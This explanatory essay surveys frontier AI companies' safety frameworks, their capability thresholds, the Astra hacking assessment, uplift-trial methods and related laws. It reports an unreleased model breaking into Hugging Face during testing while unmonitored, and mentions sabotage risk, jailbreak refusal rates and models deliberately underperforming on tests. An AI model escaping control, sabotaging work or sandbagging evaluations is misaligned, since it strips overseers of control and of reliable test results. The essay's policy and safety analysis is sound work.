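Automated hacking meets the criteria for the list. Testers can set a model to attack practice systems and count its successes. Software that runs whole operations by itself would do things that the tools of 2021 could not, and an attack on industrial or military systems could cause enormous damage at once. Break-ins at small firms would not qualify by themselves, since it would take 10,000 of them, costing $10 million each, to reach even $100 billion. Hacking is on the list because of the worst attacks a skilled attacker could carry out, so small firms benefit only if safeguards against those attacks also stop ordinary criminals.

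Propaganda is harder to classify. A very persuasive model could plausibly change the result of an election, but it isn't clear how to measure that in deaths or dollars. The effects usually build up over months, and governments ran influence campaigns long before AI. OpenAI says persuasion does not fit its criteria but doesn't say which ones it fails. Severity and speed seem the most likely.

Losses from voice-cloning fraud are hard to add up under these frameworks. Each theft is small by their standards, like the British energy company's loss to a cloned voice in 2019. That case also shows that criminals could clone voices before 2021, so the harm seems not to be "net new". But cheap cloning aimed at millions of people might count as new, because OpenAI's condition takes account of scale and cost. It is less clear whether such fraud could count as severe, because OpenAI's definition sets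 no period for adding up the damage and leaves open whether separate thefts count together. Banks can also reverse some payments, so not every loss is beyond remedy.

State surveillance meets more of the conditions than one might expect. A model that could read everyone's messages cheaply would make the harm net new, since according to Brundage and colleagues, cost was what held authoritarian governments back. The harm could also be irremediable, since closely watched people find it hard to organise against their government. But testers can measure only how well a model analyses messages, and the harm depends on what the government does next. The main harm is the loss of freedom, which OpenAI's definition of severity doesn't include. Shevlane and colleagues' definition could have included it, as they mention the widespread disempowerment of the public as a possible extreme harm.

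### What became of the older categories

| Concern | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital attacks | Tracked | Threshold | No threshold |
| Drones and other robots as weapons | No category | No category | No category, though robotics is one example in a threshold for automated research |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Threshold | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Included with biological and chemical weapons | No threshold |
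| Persuasion | Tracked in 2023, dropped in 2025 | Exploratory threshold since 2025 | No threshold |
| Voice-cloning fraud | No category | No category | No category |
| State surveillance | No category | No category | No category |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold |

The table uses the versions that appear to be in force in December 2026: OpenAI's from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from April 2026 and Anthropic's from July 2026. OpenAI's is the least settled. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, said that the company would revise the framework and needed a broader approach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) traces the decision to two events. An unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, and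 another model, Astra, seemed to be close to the framework's highest level for hacking. OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it. The old thresholds remained in use for the time being, and on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the highest hacking level.

Digital attacks moved from the old lists to the new ones most easily, at least at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic has no threshold for them, although it bans accounts for malicious hacking. Developers can still address harms for which they have no threshold. For concerns outside its framework, Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on social effects, and OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers many less severe harms.

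None of the three frameworks explains why it omits drones, but there are some likely reasons. A drone attack also requires hardware and explosives, and the steering software is usually a specialised system rather than a chatbot. A single drone also kills far fewer people than an epidemic could. For biological weapons, expertise is one of the main obstacles, and a language model might supply it. OpenAI writes that such weapons could kill millions and that few defences are available. The frameworks' criteria give priority to dangers where knowledge is scarce and one success is disastrous. Biological and chemical weapons therefore became leading concerns, although they had been far less prominent than robots in the older work on physical security.

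OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023, before Google DeepMind had a framework, and dropped it in April 2025. Google DeepMind left persuasion out of the first version of its framework in 2024, but in September 2025 it announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation", meaning the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Google DeepMind and OpenAI appear to agree about some of the facts. Google DeepMind accepts that harm from manipulation comes more slowly than other harms and that society can defend itself, and it calls the threshold exploratory. It treats these as reasons to avoid very expensive protection of the model's weights, while OpenAI left the subject out of its framework. Google DeepMind has also tried to show that testers can measure a model's ability to manipulate people. In a method that Google DeepMind (2026) described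 in March, researchers record people's attitudes, randomly assign them to one of two AI conditions or to one without AI, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. Such an experiment can show that a model changes minds, but not how many changed minds would amount to a catastrophe.

Google DeepMind's threshold also covers only part of the older worry, because it refers to beliefs that change over the course of interactions with the model. That fits a chatbot that persuades its users, but it fits less well when a propagandist uses a model to write a million posts or forge a video for people who never interact with the model.

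### Whether the list should be narrow

The best argument for a short list is that the measures attached to it are drastic. When a model reaches one of OpenAI's highest thresholds, the company is supposed to halt development until it has adequate safeguards. Few people would want development halted because a model was good at writing misleading advertisements. The Frontier Model Forum adds that separating risks by severity lets companies focus on the most serious ones, as governments do. In the UK's register of national risks, for example, an event counts as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The Forum also thinks governments broadly agree about extreme dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, whereas views of other AI risks differ more between cultures.

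There is also a practical reason to focus on harms that can be measured. If a company promises to stop when its model becomes too persuasive but has no way to tell when that is, outsiders can't hold it to the promise. A long list of such promises might also take staff away from the few tests that work.

The criteria tend to select dangers that are sudden, countable and easy to test. The resulting list shows which risks suit this kind of policy, but it can be mistaken for a list of the most serious misuse risks. OpenAI, for example, dropped persuasion, saying that it fails the criteria and that many of its challenges need solutions at the level of society. The second reason also applies to biological weapons and hacking, which OpenAI kept. Its framework calls for better pandemic preparedness if a model reaches the highest biological threshold, and for better policies on cyberdefence if one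 reaches the first hacking threshold.

A company that writes its own list can shorten it, and outsiders can only object. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework. Some praised the clearer categories and the new attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were worried.

A narrow list seems right for deciding when to halt development, but wrong for estimating how much harm AI misuse will do. Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold is a reasonable compromise, because the company commits to keep testing for a danger while acknowledging that it is poorly understood. A developer could do something similar for fraud by setting a level at which cheap voice cloning calls for stronger checks on customers, without treating it as seriously as a biological weapon.

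### How three legal instruments changed the selection

Company frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI. Legislators adopted the frameworks' general form but chose a partly different set of risks.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. OpenAI's financial threshold is at least a hundred times higher. Under SB 53, the harm must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful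 human oversight. In the last case, the act must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

SB 53 covers much smaller disasters than the company lists do, but its cyberattack clause is narrower, covering only models that act largely by themselves. It would exclude a hacker who directs an AI service at every step, as the Amazon attacker seems to have done for much of the time, however much damage followed. The law covers some fraud, because theft includes theft by deception. That would include a model that stole more than $1 billion in one incident without human supervision, but not a gang that used cloned voices to rob thousands of pensioners separately. Propaganda and surveillance are not on the law's list.

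New York's RAISE Act initially covered a similar set of harms. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted with little human involvement and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Neither state added back the political harms that the companies had left out.

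The European Union restored one of them. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The chapter on safety and security requires developers who sign it to assess their most capable models for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The description of manipulation includes attempts to influence large populations, so it is closer to the old worry about propaganda than Google DeepMind's threshold of the same name. Google DeepMind added that threshold two months after the Code appeared, which suggests some influence but doesn't prove it.

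Signatories to the Code must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, such as threats to privacy and democratic processes. These risks could include surveillance, though the developer initially decides whether such a risk is serious enough to need the full assessment.

Companies have mostly responded by keeping their own lists and writing separate documents for the law. METR (2025) published a template for such a document, based mainly on the Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, for dangers such as threats to human existence, and handles SB 53's lower threshold elsewhere. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet the new requirements in California and Europe. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Because OpenAI has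 signed the Code, it has to assess manipulation for European regulators, even though its own framework would not require a halt at any level of persuasiveness.

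## How a capability threshold works

Developers that use capability thresholds follow much the same procedure for each danger. They develop a threat model, describe the ability that would make the threat possible, run proxy tests for that ability, and judge whether the model has it. If it does, or if they can't rule it out, they add stronger safeguards. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August and September 2026 is a useful example because the company published its judgements along the way.

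OpenAI thought severe harm could result if an attacker used Astra to break into important systems, or if Astra did so without anyone's permission. Its definition of the Critical level for cybersecurity covers both. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

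Nobody can test a model on every important system, so OpenAI used substitutes. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve exploiting known flaws. But OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed OpenAI's previous model on this set, and also found and exploited two flaws that were still unknown. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and it got through the defences of both.

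On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and on September 1 it announced that Astra had reached it. The weaker judgement was enough to trigger the first controls. OpenAI isolated the environments in which it tested Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused any work that didn't meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools, and estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. Before release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests and limited its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3.

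OpenAI had to settle some of these requirements as it went. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary on the 2025 version, had noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. The framework calls for a halt in development at this level, but OpenAI halted only part of it. The company delayed its largest planned training run until August 28 and continued smaller runs under stricter controls.

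### The actors inside Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Both describe what a model can do, but each assumes a particular kind of user.

One threshold concerns existing types of weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe. Many people have such degrees, so the main worry is that the model would increase the number of potential attackers.

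The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) quotes an earlier version of this threshold, in which Anthropic assumed that the attacker had funding, up to a year and no specialist knowledge. It compared what the attacker could do using the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023. The current wording leaves all of this out, so a tester has to decide how much time and money the imagined graduate has.

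The other threshold concerns new weapons. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. Without AI better than the best models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design and use a new weapon capable of doing at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches the threshold if it can take that specialist's place. There are few such teams, so in the four-factor identity the danger comes mostly from the damage per success.

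Anthropic has changed its definition of this second actor more than once. In March 2025 it was a state weapons programme with moderate resources. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it was any threat actor, with "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as the example. The model had only to help significantly, but the harm had to go far beyond COVID-19. The current wording, from May 2026, is stricter about the model, which must replace a specialist and not merely help, but requires less harm. It isn't obvious whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach overall, and Anthropic (2026) explained only that the new version better tracks the threat the company is worried about.

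The choice of actor affects the safeguards as well as the tests. For the first threshold, Anthropic recommends protection against individuals and fairly small teams, including precautions against opportunistic theft of the model's weights. For the second, it recommends that even well-resourced attackers be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic applied this reasoning in May 2025 when it dropped the requirement that its existing security standard prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It judged that the weapons threat at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's refusals on almost any request) than through theft.

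### How other thresholds compare

OpenAI has two capability levels for each danger it tracks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open new routes. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the 2025 version of its framework, it proposed finding them by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then identifying the smallest set of capabilities a model would need. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' thresholds in May 2025 and found that most contained slight variations on one idea. The table includes this idea, which the Forum called an emerging consensus.

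| Threshold | Who is using the model | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon, and using it |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Designing and using a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known threat |
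| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production process without human help |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Nobody, or someone with only a general goal | Attacking well-protected systems |
| Google DeepMind, as of May 2025 | An actor with few resources | A substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties |
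| Frontier Model Forum's consensus | People with limited scientific expertise | Obtaining, producing or using a biological threat |

The thresholds for novices are very similar, and the Frontier Model Forum found full agreement only on the importance of novices. At the higher levels, the human user is more skilled or absent. Each of OpenAI's Critical levels includes a case in which the model does everything by itself, so the attacker's skill no longer matters.

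Although the thresholds are similar, almost every one for novices depends on a word such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that these words have no agreed meaning. Two companies could test equally capable models, find the same improvement and reach opposite conclusions without breaking their own rules. They may also measure the improvement from different baselines. The Forum advises treating the consensus threshold mainly as a reason to investigate further or add safeguards. Crossing it doesn't prove that a novice could build a weapon, since a model's advice can't supply a laboratory or dangerous materials.

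### Limits on risk and on outcomes

A capability threshold limits harm indirectly, whereas a *risk threshold* directly states how much risk is too much. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule that a model must add no more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They argue that risk thresholds are more principled, because risk is what people care about, but much harder to apply reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

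An example with invented numbers shows the appeal and difficulty of this approach. Suppose a company will accept adding at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and that 50 people a year would attempt one with the model's help. The model may then add no more than about 1 in 50,000 to each person's chance of success. If only five people would try, the limit rises to about 1 in 5,000. No experiment with a few hundred volunteers could detect either increase, and nobody knows whether the right number of attempts is five or 50.

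A company that uses only a capability threshold avoids this calculation, but it still accepts whatever risk follows when it decides that a model falls just short of "significant" help and releases it with ordinary safeguards. Koessler and colleagues' proposal would at least make the company write down its assumptions about attackers, so that others could dispute them.

*Outcome-based thresholds*, which Meta adopted, fall between the two. Meta starts with a threat scenario, a specific way a malicious user could bring about an unacceptable result. Testers then examine how much the model would help someone carry out the scenario, and the model's level depends on what they find. One of Meta's scenarios in May 2025 involved small cells of people with low or moderate skill who learn enough to succeed at complex chemical and biological work.

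The argument for this method is that it keeps actor, action and harm together. A tester who sees the whole scenario is less likely to overrate a skill that real attackers are never stopped by lacking, or to overlook a dull skill that they do need. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the main weakness is that it is hard to write scenarios that are both realistic and complete. A model could pass every test and still help with an attack that nobody imagined. Capability thresholds handle this problem a little better, because an ability such as exploiting unknown flaws is dangerous in many attacks that the testers never thought of. In practice, the two kinds of threshold often differ little. Google DeepMind derived its capability levels from paths to harm, which are much like scenarios, and the Forum found the same core idea in both kinds.

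Some rules also use *compute thresholds*, which are based on the amount of computing power used in training. These are easy to check before anyone has tested the model, but they are a poor guide to what it can do.

### When the tests run out

A test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability only while the model still fails it. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, since knowing a lot of biology is different from helping a novice through months of practical work. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that developers have released more powerful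 models by the time the results arrive.

Astra had also run out of tests, with a perfect score on ExploitBench, yet OpenAI reached a firm conclusion within a month, probably because hacking ability can be tested directly. Experts can watch a model attack a browser and see whether the attack works, but nobody can ethically watch a novice build a biological weapon, so testers have to infer an answer from harmless substitutes. OpenAI's conclusion still required some judgement, because the Critical level refers to "many" well-protected systems and the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system.

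There may be a wide gap between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to show that it is dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the redesign of Anthropic's policy, calls this gap a "grey zone". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of the redesign, Karnofsky recalls that Anthropic introduced stronger protections against weapons misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for companies to act in time but late enough to persuade governments.

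Acting before the evidence is conclusive is sensible when the safeguards aren't too burdensome. But it makes thresholds less useful for persuading others, which was one of their original purposes. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it convince governments and competitors to act. A company that says it took precautions because it isn't sure what its model can do is much less persuasive than one that says its model can help people build weapons.

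The same uncertainty affected a threshold for automating AI research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the lower of two such thresholds. But it admitted that the possibility that it had was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which partly met what the threshold would have required.

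### How much risk is acceptable

Even a perfect test would not settle how much danger a company is willing to accept. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five companies' frameworks from 2023 to March 2025 and found that none stated an acceptable level of remaining risk or planned to estimate that risk. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, but the views are the writers' own. They compare AI companies unfavourably with NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop.

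Collman and colleagues also object to how companies read test results. A test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later get more out of the model through better instructions or extra training, and the model may deliberately perform badly. But companies tend to write as though a model that tested below a threshold really were below it. Collman and colleagues also criticize how companies handle dangers that have no threshold. In 2025, Anthropic had left persuasion out of its commitments because it didn't understand the subject well enough, while promising to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat. Collman and colleagues reply that a company that doesn't understand a danger well should give a wide range of estimates for it rather than leave it out.

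These criticisms are weaker than they were, but they still partly hold. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, in which it must assess the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it, but its policy still sets no limit on that risk in advance. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" doesn't give a numerical limit either. In one set of tests using prompts designed to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on its predecessor's 59%. OpenAI has further layers of protection for requests that get through, but it doesn't say what refusal rate would have been too low.

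Any number would be mostly guesswork for now, which is the usual defence for not giving one. Collman and colleagues have a good answer to this. They say a company can state a guess, admit that it is one and revise it later. Otherwise, the company makes the same guess privately.

### Earlier and milder warnings

Adding smaller thresholds before a main one can make it less all-or-nothing. In the current version of its policy, Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but only for the automation of research. It has not yet done so. Anthropic removed the lower research threshold in version 3.0 and kept only the higher one, two weeks after reporting that it had trouble ruling out the lower one.

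Anthropic has tried warning levels before. Its first policy required a large enough buffer that a model that passed its tests would still be safe after a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024 because the science of testing couldn't support such precise predictions. In the same revision, it turned a threshold for models that can spread and survive by themselves into a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but wouldn't have to adopt new ones.

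Other companies have built warnings into their levels or tests. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework included "alert thresholds", test results that suggest a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing. Microsoft's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum quoted it in May 2025, had three levels for weapons. A model was at the Medium level if it gave an expert some help with a known threat. It was at the highest level if it gave an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous new threat, or made a known one much easier for a person with little skill. OpenAI's announcement in August that it could not rule out the Critical level also served as a warning, although its framework had no separate level for that.

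Warning levels make mistakes less serious, though they don't remove the grey zone, since each level has a blurry edge of its own. A company that declares a warning too early loses some testing time, but one that declares a top threshold too early may halt a product worth billions of dollars. Companies are therefore more likely to be honest about reaching a warning level than about reaching a top threshold.

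### Why Anthropic gave up fixed safety levels

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the most detailed system of thresholds in the industry. Anthropic had defined the first of its AI Safety Levels in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. By 2026 it thought it might soon need the higher levels.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect its models from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do so in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it nearly as much. The research organisation RAND had concluded that its top level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, was not currently achievable.

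Anthropic also argued that it couldn't solve the problem alone. If it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do safety research. It had hoped that governments would have stepped in by then. But it found that the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that its ambiguous test results made a weak case for tougher rules.

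Karnofsky gives another reason. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would require a very costly pause or slowdown. Karnofsky therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but thought the arrangement was bad for honest assessment.

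The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the threshold on new weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and to share the most worrying threat pathways with policymakers. The policy lists protection against well-resourced attackers only among its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic does promise to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that can automate research, but the company can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

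The recommendations also replace lists of safeguards with arguments. At the first weapons threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. A company can comply with a list by installing everything on it, but to make this argument it has to show that the safeguards work against particular people. An assessment that began with the model therefore has to consider attackers again. This approach is more flexible, but Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and it would like independent bodies to decide. The recommendations also still use the word "significantly" without defining it more clearly than before.

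Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI in their own names, at first reacted rather negatively. They were mainly concerned about losing the promise to pause, which had meant that releasing an inadequately protected model would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation. A pause would also have been a credible signal of serious danger, and a report that admits high risk but defends the release will not get the same reaction. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also reported that some people had lost trust in Anthropic because it had let the promise seem more binding than it was.

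Anthropic's commitment to pause was never unconditional, since an escape clause allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors were reaching the same capabilities without equivalent ones. A year earlier, Collman and colleagues had found that Anthropic had also removed a commitment to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever have stopped. On balance, they came to prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep, partly because Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

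Karnofsky defends the change more warmly. Karnofsky says the old policy worked well when its goals were ambitious but achievable. It got many departments to cooperate on making Claude harder to trick into helping with weapons, which Karnofsky believes they would otherwise have done less. Goals that nobody knew how to reach had no such effect and left staff to choose between long shots and small improvements. The new policy therefore comes with a public roadmap of specific goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding.

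OpenAI's experience with Astra is some evidence against Karnofsky's point about pressure, since OpenAI declared that a model had reached the highest level in its framework, despite the severe consequences attached to that level. But the consequences turned out to be bearable, as some training stopped for a few weeks and the model went on sale two days after the declaration. Anthropic was facing a pause that might have lasted years. Developers probably find it easier to be honest about whether a model has reached a threshold when they already have a good idea of how to meet its requirements. This is an argument for achievable safeguards, but also a reason to distrust a company's judgement about the thresholds that would burden it most.

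Outside reviewers could help with that. Williams and Freund criticised the new policy for relying so heavily on Anthropic's account of itself. The policy requires external review of a risk report only if a model crosses the research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has also been able to request a review at any time.

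## How uplift is measured, and against what

Thresholds for novices usually depend on whether a model gives "significant" help, and the most direct way to test this is a controlled uplift trial. Researchers recruit people similar to the users who worry them and give them a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as an attack. They randomly assign each person to work with or without the model. Both groups have the same ordinary tools, usually internet access, including a search engine. Ideally, the judges who score the results don't know who had the model. The difference between the groups' scores is the estimate of uplift.

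Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already differ from people who don't, for example by being better with computers. With enough participants, it spreads such differences fairly evenly between the groups, so the model is the most likely explanation for a large gap in their results.

Outside AI safety, researchers also use "uplift" for welcome gains, such as doctors making better diagnoses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends describing each trial by the AI system, the outcome, the people involved and the alternative they had. Readers can't learn much from a result such as "AI doubles success" without all four details.

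*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. If the model does as well alone as people do when using it, those people are probably just passing on its answers, and their own lack of skill is not much of an obstacle.

### Differences and ratios

Suppose one model raises the success rate at some task from 10% to 25%, and another raises it from 0.1% to 0.25% at a harder task. Both increases are 2.5-fold, but the first is 15 percentage points and the second is 0.15. If 100 people attempt each task every year, the first model leads to 15 more successes a year and the second to about one more every seven years.

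In the four-factor identity, the ratio shows how many times larger the expected harm becomes if nothing else changes, and the difference shows how many more attacks succeed for a given number of attempts. The ratio alone can make a tiny risk look alarming, while the difference alone can make a serious risk look negligible. For example, one more successful attack every seven years would be dreadful if each killed thousands of people.

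The second increase is also much harder to detect. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the first increase, and about 12,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the second.

Real results can rank differently depending on the measure. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The table shows average scores on three of the tests.

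| Test | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| A coding task in biology | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |

Of these three, AI helped least with virology if one goes by the difference, and most if one goes by the ratio.

The best-known number from this trial, 4.16 for the overall accuracy of novices with AI compared with those without it, is an *odds ratio*. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about 3.5-fold. The two measures are nearly equal when success is rare but differ more as it becomes common. A rise from 50% to 80% is a 1.6-fold increase in the chance of success but a fourfold increase in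 the odds.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the plain ratio because researchers can compare it across tasks with different scoring systems. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. That is sensible if the task is impossible without the model, but a small trial can't establish that it is. If none of 30 people succeed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%.

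### Trials of written plans

In the easiest trials to run, people only write a plan. Two early ones, both from 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, some of whom could use GPT-4. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than those without, but neither difference was statistically significant.

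By 2025 the results looked different. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that an Anthropic trial with this design had eight to ten people per group, and it lists no such trials by six other developers. In groups that small, one or two unusually able people can noticeably change the average.

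Anthropic ran a harder test on Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a full laboratory procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The graders looked for 18 possible mistakes, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 biologists using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet.

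The biologists made about a third fewer fatal mistakes with the newer model than with the older one, but one is enough to spoil the work, and even the best procedure contained two. A better score can therefore leave the chance of success almost unchanged, so the ratio of two scores is a poor guide to the ratio of successes. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 fatal mistakes would be notable. It also had the model do the task alone five times, and the model averaged 4.0 fatal mistakes, so the biologists seem to have added little to what it could do by itself.

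In the largest of the written-plan trials, run by Amazon, Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with limited scientific training and had them plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used only public tools, and another also had an unreleased model from the start. A third made a plan without the model, then revised it with the model's help in a second session. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

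Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that an improvement would count as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological results qualified. Amazon changed the model's training and its filters before release, and in a second round of tests the model no longer exceeded the limits.

Experts also rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of cases for biological weapons and 69% for chemical ones, but the model provided no material uplift for either. This is a reason not to infer uplift from what a model can write, because the people using it may not understand the advice or may have been able to find something as good online.

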